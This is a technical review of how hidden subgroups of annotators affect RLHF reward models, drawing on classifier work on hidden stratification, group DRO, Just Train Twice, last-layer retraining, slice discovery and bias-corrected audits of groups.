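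### How consistent real annotators are

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small trial of whether people's preferences stay the same. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response again in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Preferences first recorded as "slightly better" were unstable enough that the researchers tested their models only on those recorded as "much better".

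The formula requires the rate at which annotators disagree with each other and the rate at which they disagree with themselves to come from the same questions and the same kind of annotator. InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time, and these participants disagreed with themselves 32% of the time. Combining those two rates gives τ ≈ −0.09, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. The 32% is also imprecise, with a margin of error of at least 11 points.

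*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a more careful design, although its annotators rated how similar two responses were, not which was better. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed. Reversing the order would also help in preference studies, where someone who always clicks on the left would otherwise look perfectly consistent. The annotators' ratings were stable over time, but they agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Persistent disagreement would produce this pattern, though some of the disagreement may come from people using the five-point scale differently.

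Where a dataset has no exact repeats, near-repeats are a rough substitute. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched existing RLHF datasets for cases where one annotator had scored two very similar prompt-response pairs, and counted score differences of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Such inconsistencies were routine for the typical annotator, not just for a few careless ones. Some of these differences may be justified, because similar responses can still differ in ways that matter.

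Companies may already have better data from quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses a check in which annotators label some samples twice, so the developer does not need an expert's answers for comparison. This check works especially well where opinion is nearly evenly split, because an honest annotator will often disagree with an expert there. A developer who keeps the duplicate labels after checking for carelessness could also use them to estimate τ.

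### Letting people decline

Letting annotators call two responses equally good can change how much they seem to disagree. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators judged 209 pairs of responses with this option. The groups gave the same judgement on 70% of pairs and opposite judgements on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group had a preference and the other saw no difference. If the indifferent group had been forced to choose and had picked at random, half of those cases would have become opposite judgements, raising the total to at least 17% of pairs.

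Real people without a preference probably aren't equally likely to pick either response. They may pick the longer one or the one on the left, and then forced choices don't even determine μ. Suppose 20% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B and 50% have no preference, but 80% of the indifferent people pick A because it is longer. A then gets 20% + 40% = 60% of the votes, although more people prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the size of this bias is unknown, the true μ could lie anywhere within α of the observed value, subject to the limits above.

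A single "no preference" button still doesn't show why an annotator pressed it. The annotator may find the responses equally good, good in ways that are hard to compare, or both unacceptable. Separate buttons would distinguish these reasons. If people also answer twice, the developer can see whether the same people keep declining to choose, which might point to a subgroup that finds none of the responses suitable.

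### Linking two answers by the same person

Shirali and colleagues found a similar limit in their work on training. DPO goes wrong on mixed populations partly because it ignores how much users' utility differences vary, so they wanted to estimate that variance and correct for it. According to their Proposition 5.2, no M-estimator can do this consistently without information about annotators. M-estimators fit a model by minimising an average loss over the data. They include maximum likelihood and nearly all reward-model training, but the proposition does not rule out other kinds of method.

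The minimum information that solves the problem is surprisingly small: it is enough to know that the same person made two of the choices. Let p be a user's chance of picking a given response. The chance that one user picks it twice is the average of p², and the overall share of votes is the average of p. Then

(average of p²) − (average of p)² = variance of p.

In the notation of Saravanan and colleagues, m = 2p − 1, so this variance is τ/4. The two papers contain different derivations of the same quantity.

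Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict both choices when one person makes two different comparisons, then apply it to the case where the two comparisons are identical, so nobody has to answer the same comparison twice. Their method can therefore use existing data with annotator identifiers, but the estimate depends on how well the model extrapolates. In a simulation with three user types, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest mean utility.

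### Choosing between three responses

Preference datasets contain thousands of questions, and one might hope that a pattern across them would reveal subgroups that no single question can. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a case where it doesn't. Let each person's reward be a weighted sum of features such as length and formality. Half the population has weights β, and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, −β. If a pair of responses differs in reward by d for one half, it differs by −d for the other, and the share who pick the better-scoring one is

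½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½.

Every pair on every prompt therefore splits evenly, as it would if everybody guessed. This is an extreme case, since real subgroups are rarely mirror images. Shirali and colleagues allow that extra assumptions might make it possible to find annotator types in anonymous data. But the search then depends on those assumptions being right, which anonymous pairs can't always confirm.

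*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) simulates two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The fitted model's weights shrank to nearly zero, yet it looked accurate on the population's choices, with a mean squared error of 0.008. Its error on the choices within each subgroup was 0.06 to 0.07.

Asking people to pick the best of three responses can distinguish two opposed camps from people who guess at random, even when anonymous pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose the responses are long, medium and short, and the two camps are equally large. Each step up in length adds 2 units of utility for one camp and subtracts 2 for the other. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50/50, as it would if people guessed. When people see all three responses together, the standard choice model predicts that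 44% will pick the long one, 12% the medium and 44% the short, whereas guessers would pick each a third of the time. The medium response is picked less often because it is hardly anyone's favourite.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics. With at least three options, one choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people and three further conditions:

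- Very extreme weights must be sufficiently rare.
- The features of the responses must vary enough in every direction.
- People's preferences must be unrelated to the prompts and responses they see.

Most common distributions satisfy the condition on extreme weights. The last condition is the hardest to meet in practice. It fails whenever people write their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because what people ask about is often related to what they value.

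Their experiment suggests that recovering subgroups is also difficult with finite data. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person, and fitted a separate model to each type that their clustering algorithm found. For the two opposed types, the models were 51.5% and 55.0% accurate with pairs, and both were 58.4% accurate with three-way choices. Models trained with the true types reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices than with pairs.

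Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach much the same conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, without assuming that people fall into separate types. Their model gives each person a utility for every item, drawn from a multivariate normal distribution. Subgroups would show up as correlations between utilities. For example, if people who like one religious reply also tend to like another, those two utilities are positively correlated. They prove that for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise choices. If all the means are equal, for instance, every pair splits evenly whatever the correlations are. Best-of-three choices determine both the means and the correlations, up to a shift and rescaling that never affect anyone's choices.

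The amount of data needed is considerable and grows with the square of the number of items. An item here is a prompt with a response, so a real system would have to share information between items. The guarantee is also very weak when some rankings are rare. Halving the minimum probability of a ranking multiplies the required sample by about 17 million, although this is an upper bound and fewer samples may be enough in practice.

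One synthetic test involved predicting a person's choice between two items from their ranking of four others. A model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and one trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The gains were smaller on real data. On a dataset where everyone ranked the same types of sushi, the best-of-three model got 68%, against 65% for the one trained on pairs and 66% for a simple model that ignores correlations. On film and joke ratings, the best-of-three model generally did no better than the simple model.

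The correlations were still useful for a different purpose. The simple model's best two-item sushi menu was two kinds of tuna, which largely please the same people. The best-of-three model's menu replaced one of them with sea urchin, a divisive item, and more people then found their favourite on the menu. This is a sensible use of subgroup information, but chatbot preferences may not be structured like tastes in sushi.

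### What annotator identifiers add

Preference data is much more informative about subgroups when each person labels many pairs and the dataset records who gave each answer. Suppose each annotator makes 50 comparisons between a long and a short response. If everyone guessed, nearly all annotators would pick the long one between 18 and 32 times. If they were instead split into two equal camps, one preferring long responses and the other short, and followed their preference 90% of the time, their counts would cluster around 45 and 5. The totals over all annotators would be about the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires annotator identifiers.

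In the synthetic test from Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, a method that used each person's own history reached 78%, about as good as best-of-three choices, but it needed many observations per person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that enough varied pairs identify a person's weights exactly, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. No single annotator could label enough pairs to fit a large language model. In practice, researchers looking for subgroups have to pool people who seem alike or use only a few features.

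Linked histories don't remove all ambiguity either. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study platforms where ordinary users choose between responses from a stronger and a weaker model. A fully attentive user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time produces the same record as a user who always prefers it but pays attention to only a fifth of the comparisons. Repeated comparisons would help, but Cai and Li point out that a platform can't require users to annotate anything twice.

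Cai and Li resolve the ambiguity by assuming that all users would prefer the stronger model equally often if they paid attention, and then filter out those who seem careless. This is risky if hidden subgroups exist, because a user who genuinely prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and the filter would remove the people a search for subgroups is meant to find. Where the assumption fails, Cai and Li suggest clustering users or taking their prompts into account.

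### What a dataset needs to record

To make a search for subgroups possible, a dataset should include:

- a pseudonymous identifier for the annotator on every comparison, with many comparisons per person
- several annotators' judgements of the same responses
- a sample of questions that the same person answered twice, some time apart and with the responses in a different order
- separate options for a tie, for responses that are hard to compare and for declining to answer
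- every response on the screen, since splitting a choice from three or four into anonymous pairs discards information
- the labelling instructions, the recruitment batch and the position of each response.

The last item matters because τ measures any stable difference. Two groups of annotators given different instructions would disagree as persistently as two groups with different values.

Some public datasets meet these requirements better than others. HH-RLHF lacks annotator identifiers, so the impossibility results apply to it almost in full. PRISM includes identifiers, and its slider ratings let researchers treat nearly equal scores as ties. But its participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same responses. Each participant's rating history is also short.

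Community Alignment comes closest. Its individual histories are longer, and many people judged the same responses to some of its prompts. This is enough to measure disagreement between people and look for patterns in individual histories. But none of the three datasets' collection procedures, as described earlier, includes planned repeat judgments by the same annotator. Asking some of Community Alignment's annotators to judge those shared prompts again would be a fairly cheap way to measure how much of their disagreement persists.

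## Hidden subgroup failures and remedies in classifiers

Hidden subgroups are easier to study in classifiers, models that sort inputs such as X-rays or online comments into categories, than in reward models. A hip in an X-ray is either broken or not, so researchers can label subgroups afterwards and count the model's errors in each. Most known methods for finding hidden subgroups, and for training models that serve them better, come from this work.

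### Three searches in medical images

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subgroups. In schema completion, an expert lists the finer categories that matter and labels the test set with them. In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. In algorithmic measurement, a program groups similar images, and an expert inspects the groups with high error rates. None of these methods requires new labels for the training set, which is usually much larger than the test set.

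Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected that a model would do worse on a subgroup if the subgroup was rare, had less accurate labels, had subtle visual signs, or lacked a spurious correlate that the model relied on.

They used schema completion on two collections of bone X-rays. The first model detected hip fractures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.994. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) It caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Rarity can't fully explain these lower rates, because the model caught 95.7% of the rarest type, which had 29 cases.

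The second collection, MURA, labels X-rays of limbs only as normal or abnormal. A model trained on it had an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for abnormal cases with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The model did worse on degenerative disease even though it was more common, making up 43% of cases compared with 11% for hardware. The likely reasons are that metal is easy to see and that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

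A radiologist found the chest X-ray failure mentioned earlier by auditing a standard model's errors on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether they had a drain.

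| | AUC | Share of the model's positive calls that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All collapsed lungs | 0.87 | – |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

Since 80% of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition, the model had probably learned to look for drains. That makes it least reliable before treatment, when a missed diagnosis can be fatal.

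For algorithmic measurement, they used k-means, which sorts points into k clusters around k centres, on the models' internal features, the numbers a model computes from an image just before its output. For each k from 2 to 5, they took the two large clusters that differed most in error rate, and then kept the pair whose centres were farthest apart. In the chest data, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so an analyst would probably have noticed the pattern. In MURA, the high-error and low-error clusters were nearly alike, with hardware in 29% and 26% of images and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. Yet the AUC gap between the hardware and degenerative disease subgroups was 0.22, larger than the 0.17 gap in the chest data. Failing to find a subgroup by clustering is therefore only weak evidence that the model performs well on all of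 them.

The other two methods can also miss subgroups. Schema completion can't reveal a subgroup the expert didn't think of. Error auditing depends on someone spotting a pattern, which is hard when the subgroup has only a few cases.

### A model that held up

Not every model has such gaps. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray model on 2,557 studies labelled by three specialist radiologists. The model's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. It also stayed high in patients without fractures and in those without air under the skin, which often accompanies a collapsed lung. It was lowest, at 0.968, in patients who were not upright. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form, AUC was at least 0.995 in every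 subgroup.

The researchers had decided beforehand to count only a drop of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. That threshold is lenient for such an accurate model, since a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. But the result for drains doesn't depend on this choice, because the largest drop in the confidence interval was only 0.002.

Seah and colleagues credit the training labels, which cover 124 findings. A model trained to report drains and collapsed lungs separately should be less likely to confuse them. They point out that posture, the only one of the four subgroup features missing from the labels, produced the largest drop. This is suggestive at best, because a collapsed lung is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, and they didn't train a comparison model with fewer labels. The company that sells the model funded the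 study and employed most of its authors, and the test data came from the same population as the training data. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that a model can avoid the chest-drain failure.

### Training for the worst group

If every training example has a group label, a developer can directly train the model to do better on the group where it performs worst. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it work for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

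Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training minimises the average over all examples, so a group with 1% of the data gets 1% of the weight. Group DRO instead looks for

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

This is the same as letting an opponent choose non-negative weights q_g that add up to 1, and then minimising the weighted loss:

min over θ of max over q of Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ).

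The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. An earlier algorithm did this at every step, which made training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead change the weights gradually. They multiply each group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size and L_g is the group's loss, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose there are two groups with equal weights, their losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and η is 1. The new weights are

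q₁ = 0.5 · e^0.4 / (0.5 · e^0.4 + 0.5 · e^0.9) = 1.49 / (1.49 + 2.46) ≈ 0.38

q₂ = 2.46 / (1.49 + 2.46) ≈ 0.62.

The model then takes an ordinary training step in which examples from the second group count for more. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would change the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. Once the second group's loss falls below the first's, the first group's weight starts to rise again.

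The usual test for this method is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so the background is spuriously correlated with the type of bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

At first, group DRO had mixed results. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% with ordinary training to 76.9%, but both methods got 41.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and blond men are rare. The networks could memorise their training data, and once a model gets every training example right, its loss is near zero in every group, which leaves group DRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used strong regularization, which stops a model from fitting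 its training data perfectly, for example by penalising large parameters or ending training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst Waterbirds group and 86.7% on the worst CelebA group. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%, because a model that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the small groups first.

Small groups are also easier to overfit, so the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. This brought accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 90.5%. A wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

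A simpler remedy is to give small groups a fixed extra weight. This worked nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0%) but failed on MultiNLI, a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with fixed weights and 77.7% with group DRO. The smallest group isn't always the hardest one, and group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, whatever their size.

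CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic, is closer to the material that reward models handle. In the training data, comments that mention certain religions, races or other identities are more often toxic, so models tend to flag harmless comments that mention them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) report in *Just Train Twice* that group DRO raised accuracy on the worst of 16 groups from 57.4% to 69.9% but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 88.9%. They add that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well, so the group labels may have contributed little.

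The result also depends on which groups the researchers count. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) re-tested models on 72 groups, adding comments that mention two identities. Worst-group accuracy fell for every method, including group DRO. Training for the worst listed group therefore doesn't guarantee good results for its subgroups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a similar problem on Waterbirds, where most methods did notably worse when the species in the minority group changed between training and testing.

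Group labels can be sensitive too, especially when they record religion or ethnicity. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts worst-group training to protect the privacy of the training data, but its method still needs a group label for every training example.

### Training without group labels

When nobody has labelled the groups, one option is to guess them. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, do this with a method called GEORGE:

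1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take its internal features for the images in each class and sort them into clusters.
3. Train a new classifier with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

They justify clustering by noting that a classifier's output depends only on its features. If two subgroups of the same class had identical features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means their features differ, and the larger the gap, the easier it should be to separate the subgroups.

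GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, accuracy rose only from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that group DRO reached with true group labels. Clustering features from a large pretrained image model instead raised CelebA accuracy to 87.3% but worsened results on the other datasets. Without group labels, a developer would have trouble knowing which features to use.

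The clusters can be useful even when they are inaccurate. The cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained at least 91% of those images, but as few as 19% of the images in it belonged to the group. The clusters also revealed the failure of ordinary training, though they understated it. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds, but only 76.8% on the worst cluster and 63.3% on the true worst group.

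On a dataset of skin lesions, clustering found a subgroup on which GEORGE barely improved performance. About half of the harmless lesions had a brightly coloured patch in the image, which made them easy to classify. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 when the only harmless lesions were ones diagnosed by biopsy. In 70% of runs, the clustering algorithm put most of the biopsied cases into a separate cluster. GEORGE's AUC on them was 0.876, and group DRO with true labels got 0.875. These lesions seem hard to classify from the images alone, so giving them more weight doesn't help.

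Just Train Twice, proposed by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, skips the clustering. It trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data with those examples repeated many times. A briefly trained model tends to learn the spurious correlate first, so its mistakes come largely from groups where the correlate predicts the wrong label. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the first model's mistakes. Replacing each mistake with a random image from the same group barely changed the outcome, which suggests that the mix of groups matters, not the individual images.

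Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Across four datasets, it closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. A related method that keeps shifting weight to the examples with the highest loss did much worse, reaching 75.9% on Waterbirds. The highest-loss examples came from many groups and changed throughout training.

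### Retraining only the last layer

A model that relies on the background may still have learned what the birds look like. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on mismatched images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer, which combines the features into an answer, gave too much weight to the background.

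Their remedy is to keep the network, discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. This takes minutes. They compared it with the published results of other methods:

| | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds: worst group (average) | CivilComments: worst group (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | nowhere | 74.9% (98.1%) | 55.6% (92.1%) |
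| Just Train Twice | choosing settings | 86.7% (93.3%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Last-layer retraining | choosing settings and fitting the last layer | 92.9% (94.2%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |
| Group DRO | choosing settings and all training | 91.4% (93.5%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

The three remedies are within a point of each other on the worst CivilComments group, and none scores much above 70%. Giving the worst group more weight may not be the right remedy for this task, since toxicity is partly a matter of opinion.

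Later work found limits to last-layer retraining. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlates. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, observe that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, so retraining that layer cannot recover them. Choosing features from all layers gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

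### Choosing a model without group labels

Methods described as working without group labels usually still need some to choose settings, such as how long to train and how much extra weight to give certain examples. Researchers typically pick the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the settings for Just Train Twice by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both lower figures are below those for ordinary training tuned with group labels. The labelled set can be small, however. About 120 images were enough on Waterbirds, while half as many gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.0%.

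*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison, covering over 10,000 models trained with 20 methods on 12 datasets. In the hardest setting, no method had group labels for training or tuning, so methods that need groups used the classes as groups. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. These gains over ordinary training are much smaller than those in the methods' original papers. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary training (51.0% against 63.2%).

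The gains also depended on the type of problem. Rebalancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlates and by 11.9 points on those where one class was much rarer than another. It did nothing where a kind of input was only rare, and results got slightly worse where the test set contained kinds of input absent from training. Pretraining on larger and more varied datasets helped consistently. For a subgroup with few examples and no misleading shortcut, more relevant data will probably help more than a new loss function.

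Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on a model's worst class is a good substitute for group labels when choosing settings. Picking the model that scored best on this measure lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points on average compared with picking by the true groups, while picking by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. They warn against relying on worst-group accuracy alone, because models that did well on it often had lower worst-case precision. More of their positive predictions were wrong, which in medicine could mean more false alarms.

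Classifiers still show accuracy gaps between subgroups. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 44.0% accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. On images of birds on land, it reports 56.5% for waterbirds and 97.3% for landbirds. The models took only minutes to fit on one workstation, so these results are weak evidence about the best current systems, but they suggest that a quick, ordinary fit still produces such gaps.

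### Searching for groups nobody has named

Slice discovery is the search for subgroups, or slices, that a person can describe and on which a model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a widely used tool for this. It uses a model trained on both images and text to convert each input into a list of numbers, so that a picture of a snowy road ends up near the words "snowy road". It then looks for clusters of examples with similar inputs, correct labels and classifier predictions, and describes each cluster with the nearest phrase.

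To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They knew which slice the model failed on in each problem, because they had made that slice rare, given it a spurious correlate or corrupted its labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and its description exactly matched the slice's name in 35% of cases. That is useful progress, but Domino still missed nearly two thirds of the slices, even though the researchers had picked ones that were easy to name.

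A slice only helps if people draw the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* Fifteen participants looked at groups of photographs on which an object-detection model had done badly. Some groups came from Domino or a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's mistakes. For each group, participants described where they thought the model failed. The researchers then checked all 180 descriptions by finding photographs that matched each one and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

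People were right about where the model fails more often when they saw the tools' slices than when they saw random mistakes, but they were still sometimes wrong. Different people often described the same slice differently, and a description that fitted most of the pictures in a slice was not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, a slice might consist mostly of trains in snow even though the model handles snow well, because the slice leaves out the snowy pictures the model got right. Earlier studies had often counted a slice as a success if it was easy to describe. Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that a description is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on other data, although their study was small, with 15 participants and one model.

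Newer tools change the order of the steps. *HiBug2* (2025) first has a multimodal model tag every image with relevant attributes, such as weather or posture, and then searches for combinations of tags with many errors, so each slice already has a description. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose failures and a second model match them to regions of the images. It also provides a benchmark of real failures labelled by experts. *FailureAtlas* (2025) points out that a fixed test set may contain too few examples of a slice to isolate the cause of its errors. It studies image generators, which can be given new prompts to test each suspected cause. Developers can similarly write new prompts and responses to test a reward model, but someone then has to judge them.

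### What carries over to reward models

A reward model is in effect a classifier of comparisons, so a developer can put the Bradley–Terry loss into group DRO without changing the formulas. The four causes that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspected have natural counterparts as well:

| Cause | In X-rays | In preference data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few examples | cervical hip fractures | prompts in a language with few comparisons |
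| Inaccurate labels | degenerative joint disease | comparisons by careless annotators |
| Subtle signs | barely visible fractures | two good answers that differ in one fact |
| Spurious correlate | chest drains | length, if longer answers are usually better |

The classifier results are a reasonable guide to handling failures of this sort. They suggest labelling the finer categories where possible, reading the errors, and keeping a small test set with group labels even if the training data have none.

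Classifier methods assume that each subgroup's labels are right. For example, a waterbird on land is still correctly labeled a waterbird. Sohoni and colleagues formally assume that an example's subgroup determines its class. Preference data can violate this assumption, because annotators who want different things may choose differently between the same two responses.

In the college-aid example, 80% of customers prefer response A, which leaves out the grant, and 20% prefer B, which mentions it. Ordinary training scores A 1.39 points higher than B, so the loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Group DRO lowers the higher loss until both groups have a loss of 0.69, at which point the two responses have the same score. This removes the minority's disadvantage, but the reward model no longer ranks either response above the other. With bird photographs, group DRO can improve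 accuracy on the worst group by getting the model to base its predictions on the bird. The college-aid example has no better feature for the model to use, because the two groups disagree about the same pair of responses.

Just Train Twice could make a reward model rank the minority's choice first. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer response A and 20% prefer B. The first model ranks A first, so its mistakes are exactly the labels that favor B. If each mistake then appears five times in the new training data, there are 100 labels for B for every 80 for A, and the second model ranks B first. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose preference should count, which the method can't determine.

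Ordinary disagreement also makes mistakes less informative about which examples belong to a subgroup. In the earlier example, a reward model had 73.7% agreement overall and 35% on a subgroup that made up a tenth of the test set. If the same figures held for the training data, the subgroup would supply 6.5 of the 26.3 percentage points of error, or about a quarter of the mistakes. That is 2.5 times its share of the data, compared with 16 times for waterbirds on land. The other three quarters would come from the majority, many of them from close calls and careless clicks. The second model would train on those repeatedly too.

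A more basic problem with clustering is that the argument that a gap in accuracy must show up in the features holds only if the subgroups share the same correct answer. If two camps judge the same pair and choose differently, the reward model is right about one camp and wrong about the other, but the features are identical, so clustering the text cannot separate them. An expert reviewing the errors cannot separate them either, because an annotator's values are not visible in the responses the way a chest drain is visible in an X-ray. Both methods can still work where the disagreement depends on the prompt, as it does in the two parts of HH-RLHF. Elsewhere, finding the subgroups requires annotator identifiers.

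Preference data also lacks the substitute for group labels that Yang and colleagues found, which is accuracy on the worst class. Comparisons have no natural classes, because swapping the order of the responses turns "the first is better" into "the second is better". A developer therefore can't use worst-class accuracy to choose a reward model, or gain anything by balancing classes, which produced some of the largest improvements in classifiers. The remaining option is to choose by overall accuracy, which was the worst of the selection rules Yang and colleagues tested.

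Last-layer retraining may carry over better to reward models, because a developer can refit their output layer in the same way. If the network has learned to recognise factual errors but the output layer gives too much weight to length, a few thousand well-chosen comparisons might be enough to correct the balance. If subgroups want different things, retraining a single output layer would leave that conflict in place. The developer could instead train a separate output layer for each subgroup, but would need labelled comparisons from each and would have to know which subgroup a user belongs to.

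## Audits of reward models by annotator group

PRISM records who made each comparison and that person's survey answers, so researchers can check whether a reward model serves some groups of people worse than others. They split the comparisons by group and count how often the model ranks the responses as the annotators did. Some groups contain only a handful of people, which makes their counts harder to interpret.

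### Measuring the gap between groups

For a group g, the agreement rate is

α(g) = (comparisons the model ranks as the annotator did) / (all comparisons by members of g).

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest agreement rate among the groups, and disparity is the highest rate minus the lowest. A model with agreement rates of 68%, 66% and 59% for three groups has a worst-group accuracy of 59% and a disparity of 9 points.

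Both measures depend on extremes, so random error makes a model look less fair than it is. Suppose six groups supply 100 independent comparisons each, and the true agreement rate is 65% in all of them. The standard error of each measured rate is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 4.8 points.

The highest and lowest of six such measurements differ by 2.53 standard errors on average, or about 12 points, and the lowest averages about 59%. An audit of a model that treats all six groups alike would therefore find a disparity of about 12 points on average. The expected disparity rises to about 15 points with ten groups of this size and falls to 2.4 points with six groups of 2,500 comparisons each.

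Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that most of the usual summaries of gaps between groups have this upward bias, and that it is worst when some groups are small. Auditors often respond by dropping the small groups, which may exclude the very people an audit should protect. Lum and colleagues instead recommend measuring the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias has a simple formula. On average,

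measured variance = true variance + mean of the groups' squared standard errors.

Subtracting the last term removes the bias. In the six-group example, the measured variance averages 4.8² ≈ 23, and the subtraction brings that average down to the true value, zero.

Calculating a confidence interval for the result takes more care. The usual method, the bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the measure each time. Resampling adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so the intervals are too high and often miss the true value. Lum and colleagues correct for both sources of noise. On Adult Income, a standard benchmark dataset, the ordinary measures indicated statistically significant gaps between groups, but the corrected estimate did not.

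### Several comparisons by one person

The calculation above assumes independent comparisons. In practice, each annotator makes many, and a reward model may suit one person's taste much better than another's. Let s be the standard deviation of individuals' own agreement rates within a group. If K people make n comparisons in total, divided equally, and the group's true rate is p, then

(standard error)² ≈ s²/K + (p(1 − p) − s²)/n.

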